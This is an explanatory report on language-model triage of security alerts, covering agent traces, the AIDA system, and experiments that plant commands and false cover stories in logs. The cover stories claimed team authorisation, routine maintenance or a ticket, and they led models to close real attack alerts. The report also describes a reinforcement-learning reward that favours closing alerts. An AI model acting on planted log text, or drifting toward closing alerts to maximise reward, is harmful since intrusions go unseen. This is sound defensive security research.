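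Newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the newest models named in these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had very different thresholds although they came from the same company, so a SOC cannot assume that an updated model will make the same mistakes as the old one. The SOC would need to test each new version on its own labelled alerts, with the instructions and log format it uses in practice, before letting the model close any alerts.

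## Traces of model investigations: how an agent comes to close a true alert

When a model works as an agent and chooses its own searches, software can record each search, what it returned and the decision that followed. These records, called traces, can show how the model reached a wrong verdict on a labelled alert, which the verdict alone does not show. Tsegai and colleagues collected 6,235 traces, in which agents often closed attack alerts after searches that had found nothing.

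### Five ways to investigate the same alerts

The ALERT-BENCH test replays four days of logs from a staged attack on a company network. The agent starts from one alert and searches the logs through a SIEM before closing or escalating it. The sample contains 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack.

The team organised the reasoning of one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in five common ways. Some counts below are calculated from the published scores.

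| Approach | How it reaches a verdict | Attacks missed, of 225 | False alarms, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Searches step by step, using each result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
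| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, answers its own checking questions and revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

All five leaned heavily towards closing alerts. Direct-Prompt's criterion was about 1.4, whereas the best value would have been about 0.45 even if both kinds of mistake had cost the same. (The estimate is rough because it depends on a single false alarm.)

GPT-4.1 could evidently recognise most of these attacks when an investigation went well, since at least one of the five approaches caught 199 of the 225. Only 32 were caught by all five, so detection depended heavily on what GPT-4.1 happened to find in each investigation.

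### When the searches found nothing

ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record and 30.3% when at least one did. The corresponding rates were 96.2% and 37.6% for Self-Refine, and 80.0% and 27.6% for Direct-Prompt.

When they had records to read, Direct-Prompt and ReAct escalated similar shares of attacks (72.4% and 69.7%). ReAct ended up with no records much more often, which helps explain why its extra searching did not improve its results.

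An empty search can be good evidence that an alert is harmless if the search would probably have found something during an attack. In ALERT-BENCH, it was usually weak evidence. Across the five approaches, agents found no records and closed the alert in 211 of 1,125 attack investigations (19%) and 937 of 5,110 harmless ones (18%), a likelihood ratio close to 1. Closing all of these alerts would have been right only if missing an attack was less than about 4.4 times as bad as investigating a harmless alert.

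The alerts for which searches found nothing may also have been harder to judge, so these figures do not prove that the empty results caused the wrong verdicts. Tsegai and colleagues use the harmless alerts as a control, because finding records changed their closing rate by at most 2.8 percentage points. But the agents closed nearly all harmless alerts anyway, so that rate had little room to rise. A stronger test would take one alert and vary only whether the search returned its records.

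In 391 of the 602 missed attacks, the agent closed the alert even though it had found at least one record, so empty searches cannot explain most of the misses either.

### Two ways to close the alert about the 02:10 task

An agent could wrongly close the alert about the 02:10 task by accepting the cover story. It would conclude that the task was an update because it had a vendor's name and ran in the patch window. Since the agent would then hold a specific belief about what happened, the remedy would be to check that belief.

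The disguise could also work without the agent drawing any conclusion from the task's name. Suppose the agent searches for malware alerts on the server, failed sign-ins to the administrator's account, and other alerts about the same user. An intruder with the right password and a signed Windows tool may have caused none of these. All three searches come back empty, so the agent concludes that there is no evidence of an attack and closes the alert.

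Invented figures show how much a disguise can weaken such a search. Suppose a search for malware alerts finds nothing in 99% of harmless cases. If it also finds nothing in 20% of attacks by careless intruders, an empty result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and is quite reassuring. If it finds nothing in 95% of attacks by intruders who live off the land, the ratio is 0.96, and an empty result is almost no evidence against an attack.

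Other searches, such as one for a change ticket or for the same task on other servers, should raise suspicion when they return nothing. An agent that treats every empty result as reassuring would misread these results.

The traces give much better evidence that the agent relies on empty searches than that it accepts cover stories. In some of the 391 attacks missed despite records, the agent may have accepted an innocent explanation, but Tsegai and colleagues do not sort these misses by the reason given.

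### Reviewing a verdict and searching before closing

A second look corrected some mistakes but introduced many more. Self-Refine's review changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong.

After the reviews, both agents raised more false alarms and caught fewer attacks, so the reviews did not simply make them more trusting. Self-Refine's false alarms rose from 8 to 65, while the number of attacks it caught fell slightly, from 116 to 110. Chain-of-Verification's false alarms rose from about 16 to 69, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. The review made Chain-of-Verification worse at separating attacks from harmless activity, because a change in threshold alone that reduced the number of attacks caught should also have reduced false alarms.

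In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted what it already had, with its earlier reasoning still in its context.

The agents also searched no harder before closing an alert than before escalating one, although closing may end all review. The number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%. In four of the five approaches, fewer searches returned records before closing than before escalating. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 such searches before it closed an alert and 1.24 before it escalated one.

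### AIDA: a committed verdict, a challenge and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to correct these faults. It uses the same model for three separate roles and an ordinary program to run the searches.

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. The program runs them and records whether each one returned records, found nothing or failed.
2. The Strategist commits to a written verdict and cites the evidence for it.
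3. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for gaps that could change it.
4. The Judge weighs both sides. It either decides or names the missing evidence and sends the case back, for at most three rounds.

The standards for escalating and closing an alert are deliberately unequal. Escalating requires concrete evidence of malicious activity, while closing requires either positive evidence that the activity was innocent or an investigation complete enough to justify it.

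On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 attacks, or 3.1% of them. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18.0% that were attacks. Only 12 of the 230 alerts it escalated were harmless. It searched about twice as much before closing an alert as before escalating one.

The low miss rate seems to be mostly due to the Strategist. In a smaller test with 54 attacks, the Strategist alone missed 4, and so did the complete system. Adding the other roles reduced false alarms from 5 to 1 but increased the amount of text processed more than fivefold. In the full test, the Judge overturned 31 verdicts, all correctly, but each of those verdicts had escalated a harmless alert. The Judge caught none of the attacks that the Strategist had wanted to close, and it never asked for another round.

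The Strategist's instructions may explain much of the improvement. It is told that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, that a search that finds nothing is not evidence of harmlessness, and that the text of a scanning alert may contain the only sign of an attack. The team adjusted the instructions for AIDA's roles using 170 other alerts from the same staged attack, so the instructions may suit that attack unusually well. The team did not test plain ReAct with the Strategist's instructions, so their effect can't be separated from that of AIDA's structure.

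The results also depended on the model. AIDA did as well with the open-weight Qwen3.5 9B as with GPT-4.1 on the smaller test, but with Llama 3.1 8B it caught only 5 of the 54 attacks.

AIDA might close an alert about a well-disguised intrusion. The Judge's instructions allow it to close an alert if the evidence explains the activity as benign, or if the alert itself contains no sign of attacker tools, scanning or abnormal behaviour. A convincing cover story could meet the first condition, and a signed Windows tool with a familiar task name could meet the second.

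The paper's worked example has a similar weakness. An employee's account had signed in to the mail server seven times in three minutes from an internal address. The Strategist recommended escalating the alert. The Adversary objected that no sign-in had failed or come from outside the network, and the Judge closed the alert. The verdict was correct, but an intruder using a stolen password from inside the network could have left the same record.

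### Web scans and two alerts about administrator rights

Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from scans of a web server, in which the attacker requested large numbers of pages to find hidden folders or flaws in WordPress, a program for running websites. This scanning looks nothing like an administrator at work. ALERT-BENCH therefore measures how agents handle evidence but does not estimate how often they would miss an intrusion disguised as administration.

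The scans are also very easy to identify in this sample, because two rules about web-server errors produced all 220 of those alerts and no harmless ones. A fixed instruction to escalate every alert from these two rules would have missed only 5 attacks and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. That instruction would fail in most real companies, where broken links and misconfigured programs set off the same rules.

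AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that did not come from web scans. It missed all three that involved scans for network services and one of the two about sudo, a Linux command that runs a program with administrator rights. The two sudo alerts are the closest the main test comes to disguised administration. The harmless alerts were mostly successful mail sign-ins and routine network events.

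Another test used a different staged attack, with password cracking, commands run remotely and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised 2 false alarms on 317 harmless ones. For the alert it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan. The search returned only the original alert, and all three roles agreed to close the alert. This suggests that separate roles help little when they all rely on the same poor search.

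### Similar errors in other tests

No other study appears to have repeated this trace analysis on security alerts, but a test of general reasoning found a similar error. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether something was missing from a set of records. They kept the question and the listed facts the same and changed only the description of how complete the records were. For instance, a title's absence from a conference's full index shows that the conference had no such paper, but its absence from the top 20 search results does not.

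Without further instructions, three models took incomplete records as proof of absence in 37%, 41% and 76% of cases. They did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that it was incomplete. SIEM results often have this problem, since an empty list rarely shows that the server's logging was switched off. Asking the models to check their own answers raised accuracy from 83.5% to 85.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but lowered it for the other two. Self-review is therefore unreliable, but not always as harmful as in ALERT-BENCH.

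*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that end in an action, such as issuing a refund. Three agents still acted in about half of 43 cases when a record needed to justify the action was withheld. Warning them that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect, so there is reason to doubt that the similar warning in AIDA's instructions would be enough on its own.

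The same agents became more cautious when the person making the request claimed, without evidence, to have already checked the missing record. They acted in 6 to 10 cases, down from 20 to 23. In this setting, the result counts against the simple view that models believe whatever they read.

Eilertsen and colleagues provide partial evidence against the ALERT-BENCH results, using logs from an earlier version of the same collection. Their agents, which could answer "uncertain", rarely called the test's single attack benign. Two of their four models requested more evidence when they found no clear attack. GPT-5-mini requested a second round in 98 of 100 harmless runs and in none of the attack runs.

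GPT-4.1 was also an old model by the time of the ALERT-BENCH study. Jajodia and colleagues found that newer models were much better than older ones at analysing security incidents, especially complex incidents, so current agents may well miss fewer attacks than these five approaches did.

### Agents on endpoint, identity and cloud alerts

Some tests come closer to disguised administration, but most do not measure wrongly closed alerts. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) placed 74 kinds of attack in simulated companies, including stolen accounts, misused cloud permissions and malware on employees' computers. The simulation also generated harmless events that resemble attacks, such as late-night sessions and sign-ins by travelling employees. But every alert came from a real attack, so the agents could never be right to dismiss one.

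Agents running on GPT-5.5 generally found about 90% or more of the attack events, and tripling the number of misleading harmless events made almost no difference. They did much worse when an attack was slow or used legitimate access. In one scenario, a user approved a malicious cloud application that then stole data gradually, and the agents found only 44% of the attack events. When departing employees used their own valid accounts to download files in bulk, the agents found 50 to 66%. The agents usually noticed the first suspicious event but failed to trace the events that followed. An agent might therefore escalate the right alert and still greatly underestimate the intrusion.

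*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents find evidence that is definitely there. Eleven models investigated computer and network logs from reconstructed intrusions. On average, they retrieved enough evidence to establish only 44.3% of the attacker's actions that the logs could prove. With all the logs available, about 70% of those actions required at least two records to prove, for example one that identified a process by number and another that linked the number to a program. An agent's failure to find an attack is therefore often weak evidence that the logs contain none.

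Elastic seeded a Windows server with an intrusion in which a plausible program, BluetoothService.exe, loaded a malicious library. In the traces, some models declared a file malicious or harmless without looking it up in VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. Elastic gives such answers at most 6 points out of 10, even when they are correct, but does not report how often models wrongly cleared the program.

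There is even less evidence from working SOCs. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou used an agent on eight real tickets at a university. The agent cut the average time per ticket by about 40%, but eight tickets are far too few to measure how often it would miss an attack.

Designers can also build the empty-search error into an agent's instructions. *CORTEX* (2025), a multi-agent triage system, includes a procedure for alerts about new or changed Office 365 users. The agent looks up the user's record and treats the alert as needing action only if the user is an administrator. If the agent finds no record, it marks the user as "Unknown", and under this rule the alert needs no action, just as if the user were an ordinary employee.

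*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a rule that would prevent this. The system labels each required piece of evidence as found, not found, out of date, or unavailable because the lookup failed. An agent may treat "not found" as meaning the evidence is absent only if the designers have established that the source is complete enough. Otherwise, it has to withhold a verdict or send the case to a person, naming the missing evidence.

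## A controlled experiment: cover stories placed where a language model will read them

The agents in ALERT-BENCH often closed alerts about real attacks after their searches returned no records. A model can also have the right records but still accept an innocent explanation for them. In November 2026, Canale tested this by placing false explanations in the logs of a simulated company and counting how often two of Google's models closed the alert.

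### The simulated company

The experiment uses the same simulated company whose nightly backups hid copied data. Its 200 people use 343 computers and 16 internal applications, and its 23 services run on 166 servers. The simulator produces about 415,000 log events a day from 35 sources, including sign-ins, code reviews, database queries and program starts.

Canale added 26 types of attack and labelled every event that belonged to one. In one type, there is no outage, but someone uses the emergency access that lets engineers bypass normal limits during one. In others, a service reads whole tables of user data, or a colleague approves a sensitive change seconds after the request.

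The simulator also labels harmless activity that resembles these attacks. For example, an engineer responding to a real outage may request approval, take emergency access and run commands on live servers, leaving 20 to 70 events in six logs. Other harmless look-alikes are launches of new services, backups and diagnostic tools. The test therefore resembles disguised administration much more closely than ALERT-BENCH does, where nearly all the attack alerts came from web scans.

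However, Canale alone wrote the attacks, the look-alikes and the detection system, and had earlier published the design that the study tests. One person's choices therefore partly determine how hard it is to tell the attacks from normal work. The code is public, so others can change those choices and rerun the test.

Detection rules and behaviour baselines produce about 4,700 weak signals a day. A program combines the signals about each person, device or service into a risk score between 0 and 1, giving more weight to rare signals and less to signals as they age. A score of 0.7 raises an alert if it is supported by two different signals or one strong signal.

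The model receives about 85 alerts a day, each with some of the events behind it and facts such as the person's role, usual hours and on-call status. It can answer "malicious", "benign" or "needs review". Only a "benign" answer with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert.

### Attacks that the models closed without a cover story

Canale first measured ordinary triage by two models, Gemini 4 and the small, cheap Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, over a day and a half that contained 73 attacks. The detection system found 39 of the attacks. It raised 114 alerts, and for 59 of these the events given to the models included part of an attack.

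| Triage | False alarms a day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | None | 0 of 39 |
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Flash-lite with a stricter closing rule | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms. But flash-lite also closed 53% of the alerts that showed it an attack, and Gemini 4 closed 36%. An attack can set off several alerts, so closing one does not necessarily hide the attack. The last column counts only attacks for which the model closed every alert, leaving analysts none of them to review.

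The stricter rule let flash-lite close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the risk score was below 0.9. This recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks and added 4.6 false alarms a day. Giving Gemini 4 tools to look up more events recovered 3 of its 12 lost attacks but nearly tripled its false alarms.

This run contained some deception, because a tenth of the fields an attacker could write to held fixed commands to the model. Those commands had almost no effect in a separate test, so they probably do not explain the closures.

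The earlier formulas give flash-lite a *d′* of about 1.3 and a criterion of about 0.7, and Gemini 4 a *d′* of about 1.6 and a criterion of about 0.45. Both models leaned towards closing alerts. Since 57% of the alerts came from attacks, the best criterion would have been slightly below zero even if both kinds of mistake had been equally serious.

The models had no information about how common attacks were, and their instructions may have been misleading. Canale told them that "Legitimate activity that looks suspicious is common" and listed examples such as emergency access during incidents. That is true of most companies, but it did not describe this queue well. The study used only one set of instructions, so the effect of the quoted sentence is unknown.

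The models often cited the right events but misinterpreted them. When they judged real attacks, most of the events they cited (56% for flash-lite and 68% for Gemini 4) were part of the attack. Neither model cited an event that was missing from its input.

Canale also simulated letting the model's verdicts take effect automatically, either isolating an account or machine or closing the alert. In this simulation, the company contained 17 attacks in a median of 9 minutes, with 6 human reviews a day. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks in a median of 29 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. Two of the 16 automatic actions each day affected harmless look-alikes, such as an engineer working on an incident.

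### Commands to the model

An intruder writes part of the record the model receives, because whoever is acting supplies the program names, command lines and stated reasons for requests. Text in these fields can give the model instructions or simply describe the activity as innocent.

Canale tested commands by comparing the same simulated events with and without fixed instructions to treat the activity as harmless. When half of the writable fields could contain such a command, flash-lite encountered one in 13 cases and Gemini 4 did in 7. Neither model closed a case because of a command.

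Canale then put commands in every writable field of the attacks' events. With the commands present, flash-lite closed one attack that it would otherwise have kept open, but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and tended to label these cases malicious. About 10% of verdicts changed for unrelated reasons, so flash-lite's one closure may have been chance.

### Cover stories

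In the second test, either flash-lite or Gemini 4 judged the alerts, and in both cases a separate copy of flash-lite wrote a false explanation for each attack. The copy received the verdict after each try and could then write a new explanation. The successful explanations claimed that a team had authorised the activity, presented it as a routine check or maintenance, or mentioned a ticket. None of them included instructions on what verdict to give.

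| | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without a story | 19 | 4 |
| Closed after one story | 6 of the other 27 (22%) | 4 of the other 24 (17%) |
| Closed within four tries | 10 of 27 (37%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Closed within eight tries | 15 of 27 (56%) | Not tested |
| Closed under the stricter rule | 8 of 27 (30%), eight tries | 2 of 24 (8%), four tries |

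The two models' final figures are not directly comparable, because a spending limit ended the Gemini 4 test after 28 attacks and four tries each. At four tries, the figures are 37% and 17%, but with so few attacks, even that difference could be due to chance.

Most stories backfired. The model called the case malicious after 85% of the tries against flash-lite and 81% against Gemini 4. An intruder with one chance would therefore be more likely to raise suspicion than to remove it. Several tries help only if the intruder can find out what the SOC decided, and each new try may leave more evidence. Finding out is possible, since CISA's testers read one organisation's SOC email, but few intruders will be able to do so after every attempt.

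Repeated tries also make success by chance more likely. If any new text had a 10% chance of tipping the verdict to benign, eight tries would close 57% of cases by chance, close to the 56% that flash-lite closed. This calculation overstates the role of chance, because verdicts can change in either direction and most stories made the model more suspicious. Still, the 56% does not measure how persuasive a typical story is.

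Canale got a better estimate by replaying the original records, the fixed commands, and 227 stories written against the Gemini models on a small model trained for triage. The model closed 28% of cases with the original records, 28% with the commands, and 36 to 40% with the stories. The comparison is inexact because only 34 of the 46 attacks had stories, but it suggests that a story's content matters and that a single story written for another model raises the chance of closure by about ten percentage points.

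A cover story is harder to guard against than a command. The instruction to treat every field as untrusted data is a sensible defence against commands, but a stated reason for an action is data that an analyst would also read. An intruder can write such a reason as easily as an engineer can. The model could not check whether a ticket existed because the facts supplied with each alert did not include a list of tickets.

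### Other tests of text planted in logs

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found a similar contrast with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Direct commands made it label none of 120 malicious log entries benign, while fake messages from SOC staff led it to mislabel 68% of them. The rate fell to 15% when the researchers marked each field and told the model to treat its contents as data.

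Those false messages also asked for a benign verdict, so they combined a claim of authority with a command. They show that such a claim can make a command effective, but unlike Canale's test, they don't isolate the effect of a cover story. Both studies used artificial logs.

The same study found that summaries were more vulnerable than verdicts. Text that imitated the formatting of the model's input made the model omit or play down the attack in up to 96% of summaries. The model usually did this without calling anything benign, so a SOC that checked only the verdicts would miss it.

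Commands can work against other systems. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in network logs, and the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three commercial models. They defined success more broadly, counting false alarms and leaked information as well as hidden activity. A combination of filters, firmer instructions and output checks cut successful attacks by about 90%.

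Results also vary widely between models. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, planted commands in cloud logs read by eight models that were supposed to find and fix faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, while Llama 3.3 70B ran it in 86.2% of trials. Unlike triage, fixing faults gives a model a reason to run commands. Even so, a SOC cannot assume that its own model will ignore planted commands just because two Gemini models mostly did.

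### Training a small model on labelled alerts

Companies have begun to train models to triage alerts. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* lists automatically closing more harmless alerts as one of the benefits. Khanna and colleagues used reinforcement learning as the last step in training Nemotron-3-Nano. Canale's results suggest that this step needs care.

Canale trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 1,208 alerts from ten simulations. Before training, the model closed 84% of attack alerts in three test simulations. Supervised tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce the correct verdict and the attack's events, reduced this to 27%, and reinforcement learning then reduced it to 16%. Flash-lite closed 45% of the same alerts, so for these attacks the trained model was better as well as faster.

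All the attack types in that test had appeared in the training data. Canale next removed ten types from training and tested the new models on 83 alerts from four of those types. The table also gives results for 170 alerts about familiar attack types and 159 false alarms. The last two columns show the results of the earlier formulas for the unseen types and the false alarms.

| Training | Unseen types closed | Familiar types closed | False alarms closed | *d′* | *c* |
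|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 36% | 11% | 89% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Supervised, two passes | 13% | 2% | 89% | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning (three runs) | 57–86% | 14–34% | 94–99% | 1.1–1.5 | 0.9–1.6 |
| The same, held close to the supervised model | 71% | 17% | 95% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| The same, with a larger penalty for closing attacks (two runs) | 43%, 70% | 14%, 18% | 96% | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.8, 1.1 |

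In all six runs, reinforcement learning made the model close more attacks of both kinds and more false alarms. Its main effect was to lower the model's threshold for closing alerts. A second pass of supervised tuning instead made the model better at distinguishing attacks from harmless activity, without closing fewer false alarms.

The result for unseen types depends heavily on one type, emergency access without an incident, which accounted for 56 of the 83 alerts. The supervised model closed 25 of these 56 after one pass and 10 after two. After reinforcement learning with the original penalty, it closed between 41 and 55. This attack closely resembles an engineer's legitimate work, so the result is relevant to disguised intrusions, but it is weak evidence about new attacks in general. The six runs also started from the same supervised model, so they are not fully independent.

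### Why the reward may favour closing

The reward for each verdict depends on whether the alert was an attack. If *p* is the probability that it was, the average reward for each verdict is as follows.

| Answer | Reward if an attack | Reward if harmless | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | −1 | +1 | 1 − 2*p* |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5*p* |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 | 1.5*p* − 0.5 |

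Closing the alert earns more than sending it to review when

1 − 2*p* > 0.5*p*

which is true whenever *p* is below 0.4. "Malicious" becomes the best answer only above 0.5. At a 30% chance of attack, closing earns 0.4 on average, review earns 0.15, and "malicious" loses 0.05. A model that maximises this reward will therefore close an alert that it considers 30% likely to be an attack. (A smaller part of the reward, for citing the right events, is left out here.)

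Under the earlier cost formula, a 40% threshold is right only if a missed attack costs 1.5 times as much as a needless investigation. The threshold for the 02:10 task was about 0.2%.

A model may also give unfamiliar attacks a low probability, which would explain why it closes alerts about them most often. Canale treats this as a hypothesis because the model's own estimate of *p* is unknown. Every trained model stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because its training examples always contained that number.

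A test of the hypothesis gave mixed results. Raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5 lowers the threshold from 40% to about 15%, so the model should have closed fewer attacks. The closure rate for unseen attack types fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in the other.

The training method may have cancelled much of the larger penalty's effect. It compares eight answers to the same alert and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. If seven answers send an attack to review and one closes it, the closing answer scores 2.47 standard deviations below the average whether the penalty is 1 or 5. The larger penalty has an effect only when the eight answers earn at least three different rewards.

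The model also had little to learn from. Training compares the rewards of eight answers to the same alert, so a group of answers contributes nothing if all eight earn the same reward. Only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in each run contributed.

Reinforcement learning reduced closures in the earlier test with all attack types, which is another reason for caution. Canale suggests that the reward may move a model towards a certain threshold, whether it starts above or below it. That would fit both results, but the test with all attack types was run only once.

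### A fixed policy that limits what the model may close

Canale's recommended system does not rely on the model's judgement alone. Fixed rules decide which alerts it may close:

1. Rare and severe signals go directly to analysts.
2. Any other alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more also goes to analysts, without a call to the model.
3. Gemini 4 judges the remaining alerts and may close one only if it answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9.

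The system also has better-tuned detection rules and passes part of each risk score to linked people, devices and services. A suspicious event on a laptop can therefore raise an alert about its owner too.

The detection system found 127 of the 209 attacks in three two-day simulations. The rules sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of Gemini 4's answer, so only the other 25 depended on the model. It lost none of them and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

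Gemini 4 still wrongly closed 109 of the 395 alerts (28%) that showed it attack events. Each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. The protection came more from the fixed rules and from having several alerts per attack than from the model's judgement.

A perfect record on 25 attacks is also weak evidence. A system that loses 5% of such attacks would still have more than a one in four chance of losing none of the 25. After fixing the design, Canale ran three new simulations, in which the model lost 4 of the 128 attacks that the detection system had found.

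Without the rules on confidence and risk, Gemini 4 would have missed four more attacks in the original three simulations and raised 2.5 fewer false alarms a day. Applying the risk rule before calling the model instead of afterwards changed no decisions and cut the number of calls by 19%.

Better alerts mattered most. In one simulation, Gemini 4 passed analysts alerts for 37% of all attacks when it received the simpler alerts and 67% in the recommended system, with 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases.

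The confidence rule had no effect on the small trained models, because they always gave a confidence of 0.9, which was high enough to pass. When used in place of Gemini 4, the model with one pass of supervised tuning lost 15 of the 25 attacks, and its version with reinforcement learning lost 4. Both had trained on all the attack types. The model with two passes of supervised tuning lost none, even though it had trained without the ten removed types. However, it left 10.2 false alarms a day.

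Cover stories also did less damage here. Only 8 of the 25 attacks had an alert containing text that the intruder could write. The story-writing model targeted seven of these attacks and hid none of them. Twice it got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but another alert about the same attack stayed open. When Canale ran Gemini 4 again on the eighth attack's only alert, without a cover story, it closed the alert, so its verdict can change on the same evidence.

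### Unfamiliar attacks and real logs

The policy can only help with attacks that raise an alert. Canale had fixed the exceptions in the detection rules using 16 of the 26 attack types. In the first three simulations, the recommended system detected 113 of 128 attacks of those types (88%), but only 14 of 81 attacks of the other ten types (17%). Most attacks of these ten types never reached the model, so better triage could not have caught them.

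Detection was even harder in real logs. Canale tested the detection methods on 58 days of sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, which include known red team activity. With false alarms limited to 100 a day, only one alert caught the red team, and it covered 19 of 169 cases. The records came from one kind of log and had no tables linking people to their devices.

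The simulated company has far better records than a real one. Every system keeps logs, and shared identifiers link events across systems. The company also has about 49 attacks a day among 200 people, so even an alerting system that raises several alerts per attack seems to waste little of the analysts' time. In a real company, harmless alerts would fill most of their day.

Logging also affects whether a cover story reaches the model. In the simulation, the model received up to 400 characters of the details recorded for each event. A real logging system may shorten, rewrite or drop a field before the model receives it. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* examined which attacker-written fields survive in a working SIEM and influence the agents that use it. A SOC would need to repeat that check on its own logs to learn which fields could carry a cover story to its model.

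## Checking activity against authorization records instead of judging whether it sounds plausible

A cover story helps an intruder when the reviewer asks whether an administrator could have done something. An administrator could have been responsible for the 02:10 task, and a sensible reason in the log makes it easier for the reviewer to stop there. The reviewer could instead check whether this person had permission to do this, on this server, at this time, which better wording in the log can't change. That permission would appear in an authorization record, an entry kept outside the suspect system that shows who was allowed to do what, and when.

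Some guidance already supports this approach. *Enforcing the principle of least privilege*, from New Zealand's government cyber-security team, CERT NZ, advises organisations to tie administrative access to a needed action and record the justification for later review. Palo Alto Networks' *Azure AD PIM elevation request* (2026), a reference entry for an alert about temporary administrator rights, tells the analyst to "Check if the elevation is authorized". But the company rates that alert as informational, so a busy SOC may never open it.

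### What each record can confirm

Organisations keep the relevant records in several systems, mostly for reasons other than security.

| Record | What a match can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change ticket | Someone approved a described change on certain systems for a set period | Whether the work done was the work described |
| Temporary privilege grant | The account held extra rights at that time | What the account did with them |
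| Privileged-session log | An account opened an administrative session, and sometimes which commands it ran | Whether anyone had permitted the work |
| On-call roster | The person was responsible for emergencies at that hour | Whether there was an emergency |
| Software deployment record | The organisation's own system sent this software to these computers | Whether the software was safe |
| Device inventory | The computer belongs to the organisation, with a known owner and purpose | Who was using it |
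| Application consent approval | Someone accepted this application with these permissions | Who holds the application's credential now |

Only the tickets, grants and consent approvals are strictly permissions. The other records supply facts that a permission must match. A match in a single record can be misleading. The altered SolarWinds update would have matched customers' deployment records, and Drift had genuine consent from the companies whose data the intruders stole.

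Temporary privilege grants come from systems such as Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management (PIM), where an administrator can be merely eligible for a powerful role and activate it when needed. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) explains that an organisation can require approval, multi-factor authentication (MFA) or a written justification for each activation. For roles that control resources in Microsoft's Azure cloud, an activation can last from 1 to 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*. Because approval is optional, a PIM record may show only that someone using the account requested the rights and received them automatically.

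Barrett, Joyner and colleagues point out in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a book by Google engineers, that a log entry showing that someone opened an interactive session reveals little about what they did next. A knowledgeable insider can easily evade a log of typed commands, and even a full transcript can be hard to review because some programs constantly redraw the screen. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving administrators small, single-purpose tools, so that the log records specific actions, such as installing a configuration file with a certain fingerprint.

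### Looking up the 02:10 task

Suppose the account in the 02:10 alert belongs to an administrator named Lena Roth, and the reviewer has access to the organisation's change tickets.

1. The reviewer takes the account, server, action and time from the log. The task's name and description are left out, because whoever created the task wrote them.
2. The reviewer searches the change system for that server and time. Searching only for a ticket number quoted in the alert would let an intruder choose which record the reviewer reads.
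3. The reviewer compares the ticket's scope with each of the four facts, and checks that someone approved the ticket before 02:10. A ticket written the next morning may be honest paperwork, but it can't show that anyone had permission at the time.
4. The reviewer phones Lena on a number from the staff directory. An email or chat message might reach the intruder instead. It is better to ask what she did on the server that night than to describe the task and ask her to confirm it.
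5. If the ticket covers all four facts and Lena recognises the task, the reviewer closes the alert and attaches the ticket. If nothing matches, the reviewer escalates.

The third step matters most when a ticket exists but covers something slightly different. In this invented case, the search finds a ticket for a software update.

| | In the log | In the ticket | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Lena's administrator account | Lena Roth | Yes, if Lena was using the account |
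| Server | Application server 4 | Application servers 1 to 6 | Yes |
| Time | 02:10 | 01:00 to 04:00 | Yes |
| Action | New task that starts a Windows tool | Install the vendor's update | Unclear |

A reviewer who checked only that a ticket existed would close this alert. The comparison leaves the action unexplained, so the reviewer can ask Lena specifically about it. The deployment record may also help. If it shows that the update created the same task on the other five servers, the task was probably part of the installation.

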